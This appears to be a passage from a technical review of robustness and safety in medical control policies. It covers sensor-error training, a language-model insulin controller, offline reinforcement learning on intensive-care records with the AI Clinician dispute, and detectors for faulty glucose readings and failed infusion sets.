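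| Robot | Training | Exact readings | Random errors | Most harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | With penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker | With penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | With penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random errors barely affected the ordinary policies, but harmful errors within the same limit reduced their reward by about 80%. A policy that passes a test with random noise may therefore still be fragile. The penalty helped in every case, though the hopper still lost 60% of its reward and the walker about half. A cruder approach, which fed the policy harmful readings for half of its training, failed completely. The hopper's reward fell to 174 even with exact readings.

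Making a medical controller less sensitive to sensor errors can also weaken its response to real changes in the patient, a tradeoff that did not appear with these robots. Suppose the dose formula gives one unit for every 50 mg/dL above target. A reading error of 20 mg/dL then changes the dose by 0.4 units. Halving that change also halves the response to glucose itself, so a person who is actually 80 mg/dL above target gets 0.8 units instead of 1.6 and stays high for longer. The penalty limits the harm from any error inside $B(s)$, including a constant offset, but it does not correct the reading. A reading that is 80 mg/dL too high would be far outside a 20 mg/dL limit, and widening the limit to include it would force the policy to give nearly the same dose at 110 and 190 mg/dL. The formal analysis also assumes that the error for a given state stays the same over time, so it does not cover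 drift.

### Adding a second measurement

A second sensor adds information that filtering and training cannot. If two CGMs have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 11 mg/dL, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 7.8 mg/dL. Unlike smoothing over time, averaging the two readings adds no delay. However, averaging does not remove errors that the sensors share. For example, both lag behind blood glucose, and someone who sleeps on one side may press on both.

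Two sensors can reveal a bias in one of them but cannot show which one is wrong. If they read 110 and 190, the average is 150, which is wrong whichever sensor is right. A third sensor usually resolves the disagreement. For example, the middle value of 110, 112 and 190 is 112. Few people would want to wear three CGMs, so in diabetes the practical second measurement comes from a finger-stick meter.

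*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers built on general language models with such a meter. The language model reads the recent data, keeps written notes about the patient and chooses an action, such as an insulin dose, carbohydrate or a finger-stick test. In the main test it made a decision every hour, plus a few more when something happened, and received no reports of meals or exercise. Of the 212 simulated tasks, 36 had sensor errors, including false highs during exercise, false lows after meals, signal gaps and bad calibration. Over all 212 tasks, the controller based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 out of 100 for glucose control. OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller with hand-written rules, scored 71.2, and the other four language models scored between 66.3 and 70.6.

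Two individual cases show how much the meter helped. In one, a virtual nine-year-old girl takes insulin for breakfast, misses the meal and then exercises, while her CGM reads too high. On the first morning, the CGM read about 94 mg/dL and the meter read 50, so the controller gave 12 grams of carbohydrate. The next morning it checked again, found that the meter read 51 and the CGM about 91, and gave 15 grams. No filter could have recovered the true values from the CGM's steady readings in the 90s. On the third morning, the controller reduced the background insulin before her glucose began to fall. Over the three days, her glucose was below 70 for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS.

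The controller did badly in the other case, in which a virtual teenager's insulin was leaking at the infusion site and her CGM intermittently drifted upwards. Finger-stick tests exposed the sensor error and could correct the glucose reading, but the controller had no direct measurement of how much insulin was reaching her body. Its written reasoning repeatedly attributed the insulin's weak effect to unreported food or a change in her needs. Over three days it requested 60 doses but replaced the infusion set only once, after 13 hours. The replacement raised delivery from 15% of the intended dose to 100%, but the leak came back on each of the next two days. Glucose was between 72 and 144 mg/dL for 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS, and never fell below 70 under either controller.

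## Hospital records: treatment policies learned from past patients

Unlike simulators, hospital records show what happened to real people, but only under the treatment each person received. Researchers use these records to train policies by offline RL and to estimate how well those policies would have done. Most of this work concerns intensive care, where staff and monitors record each patient's condition around the clock. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, counted 21 studies of RL in intensive care from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug doses. The policies in this section are all learned, and none controlled a device.

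### How the AI Clinician learned from records

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, and they vary widely in how much of each they give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for both treatments in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and trained the policy on four-fifths of them:

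1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age.
2. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar blocks. Each group served as one state.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, including none, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used these frequencies as a model of how patients respond.
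5. A program computed the policy with the highest expected reward in that model, with +100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died.

There are 18,750 combinations of state and action, and the training records contain roughly 200,000 blocks. Each combination therefore has about ten blocks on average, and the unusual ones have far fewer. Counts this small can make a useless dose look flawless. If five patients each have a 20% risk of dying and receive a dose that does nothing, all five survive with a probability of 0.33.

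Komorowski and colleagues excluded any transition they had seen fewer than five times, which keeps the policy from recommending doses that clinicians almost never gave. A later sepsis policy, in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), similarly cannot recommend a vasopressor in a state where the records contain none. This rule also makes the policy's choices match clinicians' more often, because it leaves fewer ways for them to differ.

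### Judging a policy without using it

The usual way to score such a policy is importance sampling, which relies on past patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain its limits with sepsis as their example. Each patient $n$ gets a weight

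$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that clinicians would. If the policy recommends exactly one action in each state, a single disagreement at any point makes the whole weight zero.

Suppose clinicians choose the policy's recommended action with a probability of 0.8 at each of 20 steps. Only $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of past treatment courses match the policy at every step, leaving about 115 patients in 10,000. Each gets a weight of about 87 so that together they represent all 10,000. The table shows how quickly the evidence shrinks as the policy departs from past care. The last column assumes that 20% of the matching patients died.

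| Chance of a match at each step | Full matches in 10,000 patients | Standard error of estimated mortality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 3,585 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 1,216 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 115 | 3.7 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.60 | fewer than 1 | no estimate |

A policy that saved two more patients in every hundred would be a major advance in sepsis care, but the random error at 0.8 is nearly twice as large as that improvement.

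Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the score within the range of observed outcomes, but it adds some bias and does not increase the number of matching patients. When Gottesman and colleagues tried several methods on 19,275 sepsis patients, the unweighted scores varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. A model fitted to the records gave a much steadier score of about 70 for the learned policy, even though a score of 50 would have meant that nobody died. One weighted method that used such a model scored the learned policy higher than the doctors, but a weighted method that used no model did not.

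Another common method, fitted Q evaluation, does not need whole courses to match. It trains a network to estimate the value of each action, using the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the new policy would take in the next state. If clinicians rarely took that action in such states, the network has to extrapolate. So the evaluation can suffer from the same overestimated values as the training, and a policy that exploits an error may also get a good score for it.

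### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy, the AI Clinician, on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive care units. With weighted importance sampling, the policy scored 84.5 and the clinicians 56.9. The policy would have given less fluid on average than the clinicians did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time rather than 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality.

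To avoid weights of zero, the evaluation assumed that the policy would choose its recommended action 99% of the time, with the remaining 1% spread over the other 24 actions. Even so, if doctors choose the recommended dose 80% of the time and one alternative the other 20%, a single disagreement cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 600.

The size of the claimed benefit is a reason for doubt. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion between a policy's score $V$ and mortality $m$:

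$$V\approx100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

With the AI Clinician's discount of 0.99 and about 14 blocks per patient, the clinicians' score corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score corresponds to a mortality between 1% and 2%. That would mean changing the doses of two treatments prevents nine in ten deaths, which is hard to believe.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out another odd result in the original paper. A policy of never giving intravenous fluids or vasopressors outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues had built. Jeter and colleagues blamed the scoring method, which lets a policy score well by disagreeing with clinicians about the sickest patients. When such a patient dies despite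 vasopressors, the death counts against the clinicians but has almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have withheld the drug.

Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-treatment policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients, those who received neither treatment. But they argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because a policy that exploited it would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a good answer to the charge that the policy learned to do nothing, but it does not show that the patients behind the policy's score of 84.5 were as sick as those behind the clinicians' score of 56.9.

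Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones, and plotted its advice for one patient. For several hours the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, the usual treatment threshold, but the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, built from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They are right that one patient's results under a different model are weak evidence about the original.

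Still, Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same tendency in their own sepsis policies, which recommended minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records had almost no minimally treated patients for comparison, the algorithm rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) attributes a similar argument about rare actions to Jeter and colleagues, but in their own paper they mainly fault the scoring and the way the model represents patients.

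According to the reply, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% or fewer had in the other 237. A threshold of 5% rules out doses that nobody tried, but it leaves little evidence about a whole course of treatment. If clinicians take the recommended action 5% of the time, only about six patients in a million will receive it for four steps in a row.

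### Later safety tests

Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then checked the system against four choices that experts considered hazardous. The research team included three of the system's developers. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid the patient has.

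| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor level | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Low arterial and central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid level | 37.4% of 9,409 |

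The original AI Clinician made these choices less often than clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Over all 984,269 decisions, the clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, which lowered its total to 18,929.

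These results weaken the criticism that the AI Clinician leaves low blood pressure untreated, since it did so less often than doctors. But the improvement was only about 6% before retraining and 12% after. Some of the doctors' decisions not to treat may also have been sensible. They left low pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure, who perhaps looked well enough at the bedside.

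The scores in the same study are harder to accept. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. If the scale still runs from −100 for death to +100 for survival, 99.5 means almost nobody would die under the original policy, and 0 means at least half of the clinicians' patients died. In the original Boston data, only 18.9% died within 90 days. The counts of hazardous choices are much better evidence, because they don't require guessing what would have happened under another treatment. But they cover only dangers that the experts had listed and that appear in the records.

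Komorowski and colleagues had called for prospective trials, but some later work instead examined how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. This kind of experiment can test whether advice changes what doctors prescribe, but it can't show whether patients benefit from the change.

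### How records distort the patient's state

Grouping measurements into fixed time blocks can reverse the apparent order of events in the data a policy learns from. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg for an hour, a nurse starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next three hours. The AI Clinician's data combine the average pressure over the four-hour block, about 69, with the highest vasopressor dose in that block. The block then looks like a patient with adequate pressure who received a vasopressor anyway. Jeter and colleagues warned that the policy could learn to copy this apparent practice. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour blocks are coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

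In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) built a dataset that keeps the original timing of events. It contains 376,310 insulin infusion decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients. Each glucose measurement counts as a decision, because that is when a clinician would be most likely to ask for advice. The program receives up to 400 past events, each with its own time, instead of a summary of the last few hours.

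Frost and Harris trained two RL algorithms on the same inputs, each in two versions. The standard version multiplied later rewards by 0.95 at every decision, regardless of the time between decisions. The other multiplied them by 0.999 for every minute, or 0.97 after half an hour and 0.79 after four hours. For both algorithms, the two versions produced policies with different estimated values, and a policy that accounted for the real timing had the highest. However, Frost and Harris estimated these values with fitted Q evaluation, which they acknowledge is prone to extrapolation errors.

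Missing values cause a different problem. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) filled them in using rules that depended on how often a variable was missing. For some variables they repeated the last value up to a time limit, and they used the average when a patient had no initial value. A patient whose blood acidity nobody measured may therefore appear to have an average result. Doctors often order a test because they are worried, so a missing test can be informative, but the policy's input does not record that it was missing.

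Charting errors can also corrupt the recorded treatment. In the multi-hospital data used to test the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. If a search misses one of these labels, a treated patient looks untreated, and the patient's recovery becomes evidence for withholding the drug. Other facts are never charted; *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath. Software with an incomplete fluid balance may recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much.

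The AI Clinician's data also included some laboratory results that would not have been available to the doctors when they chose the dose. A policy that relies on such results would do worse at the bedside, where they would not be available in time either.

Cleaning the training data removes obvious errors but also leaves fewer extreme inputs. Frost and Harris excluded extreme laboratory results and all changes in the insulin rate of more than 5.5 units an hour. This is reasonable for training, but once the policy is in use, a faulty sensor or a very sick patient can still produce an extreme value, which would be out of distribution for the policy.

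Even with clean data, the learned policy depends heavily on how measurements are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same measurements into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering program. The policies from the four later runs agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

### A policy that defers to clinicians

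One response to weak evidence is to depart from past care only where doing so seems to matter. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the urine. It uses data from 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan by patients who needed extra oxygen, including many outside intensive care. The policy decides once a day whether to give the drug, using the previous day's data, so it cannot use results that arrive later.

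The researchers sorted patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, neither choice seemed to affect survival much, so the policy leaves the decision to the clinician. In 22 states it recommends what most clinicians chose. In the remaining two it always recommends the drug, which clinicians gave only about a third of the time.

Deferring makes the policy much easier to evaluate. Where it does whatever clinicians do, the ratio in the importance-sampling formula is 1, and the patient's weight does not change. A common measure of the remaining evidence is the effective sample size:

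$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all weights are the same, and falls when a few patients have most of the total weight. In the earlier example of 20 steps, it would be 115 out of 10,000. Lee and colleagues, who scored their policy with weighted importance sampling, report an effective sample size of 3,168 for 6,805 stays from 2019, a year they had kept out of training. When they removed the deferral, every policy's effective sample size was below 10% of the number of stays in the validation data, and they could not evaluate any of the policies reliably.

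Estimated mortality fell modestly, from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from slightly below zero to 1.05 percentage points. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, but the effective sample size was only 550. Patients in those states had somewhat worse kidney function than average, which may explain why doctors withheld the drug. If doctors withheld it from the frailest patients for reasons missing from the chart, the drug would look better in the records than it is.

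### Patients unlike those in the records

Testing a policy at another hospital comes closest to showing how it handles a distribution shift. The AI Clinician's results differed between its two databases. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received about 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended, while the data from the other hospitals showed no visible effect. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was small, with 3,417 patients, and that the graphs averaged the gaps between each patient's actual and recommended doses, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. That explanation is fair, but it also weakens the original claim that patients did best when their doses matched the policy.

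The second database was also less varied than its size suggests. Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of its 459 intensive care units because their drug records were too sparse, and missing doses would have spoiled the analysis. But this left out the hospitals whose data least resembled Boston's, and a policy in real use would be most likely to receive unfamiliar inputs at those hospitals.

In 2021, Roggeveen and colleagues studied the transfer between continents of a policy for managing blood pressure and circulation in sepsis. Frost and Harris list the study among the work that followed the four-hour Boston data. A transatlantic comparison can reveal differences in patients and in medical practice. However, if doctors in the second country treat sepsis differently, fewer of their patients will have received the treatment the policy recommends, so the policy's score becomes less certain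 where the shift is largest.

Kondrup and colleagues studied unusual patients within one database. Their policy, DeepVent, recommends three ventilator settings: the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen, and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. They trained it with CQL and compared it with DDQN, a form of Q-learning without CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions. They classed a patient as out of distribution if any measurement at the start of ventilation was in the top or bottom 1%. About a quarter of patients met this definition.

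The highest possible score was 1, for a patient certain to survive to 90 days. DDQN's average estimate was above 1 for ordinary patients and further above 1 for unusual ones. DeepVent's average estimate was below 1 and nearly the same in both groups. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) later found the same contrast between DDQN and CQL.

An estimate below 1 can still be far too optimistic, such as 0.7 for a patient whose true expected score is 0.2. The scores for all patients also suggest some error in the method. Doctors scored 0.50 on actual outcomes, a network trained to copy them scored 0.57 by fitted Q evaluation, and DeepVent scored 0.74. Such a network can do better than the doctors it copies by avoiding individual doctors' odd choices, but part of the gap between 0.50 and 0.57 may come from the evaluation.

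DeepVent's settings are easier to judge than its scores. It mostly chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 ml per kilogram of ideal body weight, within the usual safe range, whereas DDQN often chose more than 15. DeepVent recommended much the same settings for unusual patients as for ordinary ones, which Kondrup and colleagues take as a sign of safety. This similarity does rule out wild recommendations for the unusual patients, but a policy that failed to detect anything unusual about them would also produce it, and some of them may have needed different settings.

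The AI Clinician also has no mechanism for detecting unfamiliar patients. It assigns each new patient to the nearest of its 750 states, however far away that is, and recommends the action for that state. Its developers trained it only on adults' records, but if someone entered a child's data, the software would still find a nearest state and recommend an adult's dose.

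## Tests of detectors for unfamiliar inputs and faulty sensors

The AI Clinician recommends a dose for any patient, however unusual, because its software doesn't check whether the input resembles its training data. A detector adds this check by computing a score for each input and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad inputs but also flags more good ones, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. Delay also matters, because a pump may deliver several wrong doses before the alarm.

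### How detectors score an input

The simplest detector sets limits on each reading and on its change since the last one:

$$g_{\min}\le g_t\le g_{\max},\qquad -a\le g_t-g_{t-1}\le b$$

Anyone can inspect such limits, but choosing them is hard. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) tested fixed alarm rules on virtual patients in two simulators. The rules raised an alarm if glucose left the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, fell by 5 mg/dL or more between readings, rose by 3 mg/dL or more, or stayed unusually high or low for about 25 minutes. In one simulator they missed 32% of hazardous samples and gave false alarms on 2% of safe ones. In the other they missed no hazardous samples but gave false alarms on 99% of safe ones. Sensor noise may explain some of the false alarms. If each reading has an independent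 random error with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, more than half of all readings will break one of the two rate limits even when glucose is steady.

A second approach compares each reading with a model's forecast. One large gap may be chance, so the detector can add up the gaps over time:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+|y_t-\hat y_t|-b\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the reading, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast, and $b$ is now an allowance for ordinary forecast error. Suppose $b$ is 5 mg/dL and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds 30. A sudden error of 80 mg/dL sets off the alarm immediately. If the gap between reading and forecast is 12 every time, each reading adds 7 to $S_t$ and the alarm sounds at the fifth. A constant gap of 4 never sets it off, because it is smaller than the allowance.

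But the forecast starts from earlier readings. If a sensor jumps by 80 mg/dL and stays there, the next forecast starts from the false level, and the gap between forecast and reading mostly disappears. So the detector has to catch the jump when it happens, and it may miss a slow drift.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how several measurements normally vary together. For an input $x$ it is the square root of

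$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly they move together. Take two measurements, glucose half an hour ago and glucose now. Suppose both average 140 mg/dL in training, with a standard deviation of 40 and a correlation of 0.9. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances from the average in standard deviations, the formula becomes

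$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-1.8\,z_1z_2+z_2^2}{0.19}$$

Readings of 100 and then 180 are each only one standard deviation from the average, so limits on individual values would accept both. But the pair has $D^2=20$, and if the training data follow a bell curve, only about 1 pair in 22,000 scores that high. Readings of 200 and 200 are further from the average, but their $D^2$ is only 2.4 because steady high readings are common.

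The method treats the training data as one oval cloud. If the data came from two separate groups, such as small children and large adults, the average would lie in the empty space between them, and an input near that average could get a very low score even though it resembled neither group.

Another score comes from training several models on the same task and measuring how much they disagree:

$$u(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

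where $f_m(x)$ is the output of model $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is the average output. If five networks forecast glucose of 98, 99, 99, 101 and 103, then $u$ is 3.2. If they forecast 60, 90, 100, 110 and 140, it is 680, although the average forecast is 100 both times. The weakness is that networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then they agree.

Detectors based on reconstruction error need no forecast. A network called an autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. It learns to rebuild the inputs in its training data, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar input. In the two-reading example, the simplest autoencoder keeps only the average of the two readings and rebuilds both as that average.

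| Glucose 30 minutes ago, then now (mg/dL) | Mahalanobis $D^2$ | Rebuilt as | Reconstruction error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200 | 2.4 | 200, 200 | 0 |
| 100, 180 | 20 | 140, 140 | 57 |
| 400, 400 | 44 | 400, 400 | 0 |

Both scores flag the unusual rise. The reconstruction error misses the pair of 400s because the readings, though extreme, fit the usual pattern of two similar values. A larger autoencoder is less predictable, but it can also reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well.

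### Why most alarms can be false

Faulty readings are rare, so even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of readings are faulty, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 readings, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general the share is

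$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of readings that are faulty, $s$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Reducing $f$ to 1% raises the share of correct alarms to 48%. A CGM that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, though, so a false-positive rate of 1% still means about three false alarms a day.

Low-glucose alerts on a real sensor show the same effect, although they warn of a condition in the patient rather than a fault. In *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, a laboratory analyser confirmed 903 of 1,023 alerts for glucose above 250 mg/dL within 15 minutes. It confirmed 92 of 167 alerts for glucose below 70 mg/dL and 5 of 42 for glucose below 54 mg/dL. Some of the unconfirmed alerts for glucose below 54 mg/dL were probably still useful, because a person at 58 mg/dL also needs sugar.

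Requiring two suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from three a day to about one a month. CGM errors tend to persist, so the real reduction would be smaller. Waiting for the second reading would also delay the alarm by five minutes.

Checking many measurements at once flags more patients by chance. With only fourteen independent measurements, Kondrup and colleagues' 1% rule would flag about a quarter of ventilated patients by chance alone, roughly the share it did flag.

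### Compression lows

A compression low can also cause controller errors as it ends. When the person rolls over, the reading climbs steeply back to the true value, and a controller that detects unannounced meals may misclassify the climb as a meal. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, warn that this could lead to too much insulin and a real low. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes the opposite problem in a child whose closed-loop system repeatedly cut insulin after false lows. The child's glucose then often rose too high, and several times someone had to correct it by hand.

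Baysal and colleagues (2014) developed an early detector that uses only the CGM signal, combining rate limits with forecasts from a Kalman filter. Bequette and colleagues explain that a compression low generally begins when the glucose reading falls faster than the body's glucose level can. It ends at least 15 minutes later, as the recovery levels off.

The test data came from more than 1,125 nights at home with a pump that stopped insulin when it predicted a low. An engineer reviewed the traces and marked about 3% of the readings as compression lows. The detector found 88% of the events, and other settings reduced false detections to 1.7%. If one setting achieved both figures, and the 1.7% is the share of good readings wrongly flagged, about 62% of the flagged readings would be compression lows. That is much higher than the 15% in the example above, partly because the fault is three times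 as common. The researchers compared 178 combinations of settings on these same nights, so the best results are probably a little optimistic.

More recent results are lower. *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Idi, Manzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods that learn without labelled examples. The best in simulation was Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any point isolated after only a few splits. On virtual patients, it found 74% of compression lows, with an average of two false alarms in ten days. On 72 real traces from 36 adults, it found 55%, with three false alarms in ten days.

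The adults each wore two sensors, so experts could see when one trace fell and the other did not. The detector received only one trace. Even with two, the experts sometimes disagreed about what counted as a compression low, and errors in their labels may explain part of the drop from 74% to 55%. The detector also had an advantage over any controller because it analysed each recording afterwards and could use the rebound to recognise the fall. A controller has to choose a dose while the reading is still falling.

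### Failed infusion sets

Sometimes the glucose readings are right but the insulin doesn't reach the body. The thin tube that carries insulin under the skin can slip out, leak or become blocked. Pumps can sense a rise in pressure, but many of these failures don't cause one. A detector then has to infer the failure from glucose that keeps rising despite extra insulin.

Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, compared the last hour with the last 24 hours, so that each person served as their own reference. Their alarm required three things together:

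1. Average glucose over the last hour had stayed above the 24-hour average for long enough, and by enough, to exceed a limit on the accumulated difference.
2. Glucose was still rising.
3. The estimated insulin in the blood was more than 40% above its 24-hour average.

They tuned the limits on one set of recordings and tested them on two others.

| Recordings | Failures | Days of data | Detected | False alarms per day | Median delay (minutes) |
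|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set, 20 people | 23 | 353 | 71.8% | 0.28 | 262 |
| First test set, 18 people | 15 | 276 | 73.3% | 0.27 | 210 |
| Second test set, 13 people | 10 | 107 | 71.4% | 0.28 | 280 |

False alarms occurred only once every three or four days, but real failures were even rarer. The figures imply about 99 false alarms and 16 or 17 correct ones in the tuning set, so only one alarm in seven was correct. Many of the false alarms would still have been useful. Median glucose when they occurred was 292 mg/dL, and four in five came within two hours of a meal, mostly because the person had taken too little insulin for it.

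The delay is harder to accept because glucose was typically between 264 and 300 mg/dL by the time of the alarm. The researchers didn't know exactly when each infusion set had failed, so they estimated the start from the last low point in the glucose trace. The detection rate is also uncertain, because clinical staff sometimes replaced a failing set before the detector could have reacted. The failures it missed had lasted 4.9 hours on average, compared with 10.6 hours for those it found.

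A much simpler alarm, which sounds when glucose reaches 305 mg/dL, also detected 73% of the failures in the first test set, but the newer detector raised fewer false alarms there.

The detector is itself vulnerable to distribution shift because its estimate of insulin in the blood assumes a certain speed of absorption. When participants received hyaluronidase, an enzyme that makes insulin act sooner, the detection rate fell to 44.4% and false alarms rose to 0.33 a day. Howsmon and colleagues advise retraining the detector for any insulin with a markedly different profile.

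Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were not using a closed loop. In recordings of ten infusion sets from a closed-loop study at a diabetes camp, the detector found both failures and gave 0.32 false alarms a day. In a later study, *Real-time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, Howsmon, Baysal and colleagues detected 73.3% of 15 failures, with 0.27 false alarms a day, but the participants used a sensor and pump without automatic control.

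### Monitors that check the controller's commands

A monitor can also check each command before the controller carries it out. Zhou and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind, using their fixed rules as a comparison. It judges each command by the patient's glucose, active insulin and the trends in both. Under one of its twelve rules, the controller must not reduce insulin when glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is low and falling. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and a program learned from simulated failures what counts as "low" for each patient.

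The tests used two conventional controllers, each with ten virtual patients and 8,820 simulated nights without meals. In each simulation, the researchers corrupted either the glucose value inside the controller or the insulin rate it sent out. Between 34% and 39% of the simulations became hazardous.

The monitor missed at most 2% of hazardous samples and gave false alarms on at most about 1% of safe ones. False alarms were more frequent when counted by night. They occurred in 12% of the hazard-free simulations with one simulator and 10% with the other, so a user would be disturbed about one night in nine. On average, the monitor gave two hours' warning. When allowed to replace unsafe commands, it prevented 54% of the hazards and caused 8 new ones. A monitor that used a model of the patient to predict only the next reading prevented 4.3% and caused 123.

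For three patients, Zhou and colleagues compared personal thresholds with thresholds learned from other people. The monitor missed 2% or less of hazardous samples with the personal thresholds and between 21% and 28% with the general ones. A new user would start with the general thresholds unless the maker already had a good model of that person.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later system from the same group, replaces the rules for detecting danger with neural-network forecasts. One network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes, and another predicts it two hours ahead. The longer forecast gives more time to act but is less accurate. If either forecast leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the software plans a gradual path back to the target and calculates doses to follow it.

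In 17,640 simulations, the 30-minute network missed no hazardous run. The complete system intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% of the 11,095 hazard-free runs, without causing any new hazards. It kept glucose within range in 92.8% of the 6,545 runs that had been hazardous. Glucose fell below 70 in 0.7% of those runs and never below 54.

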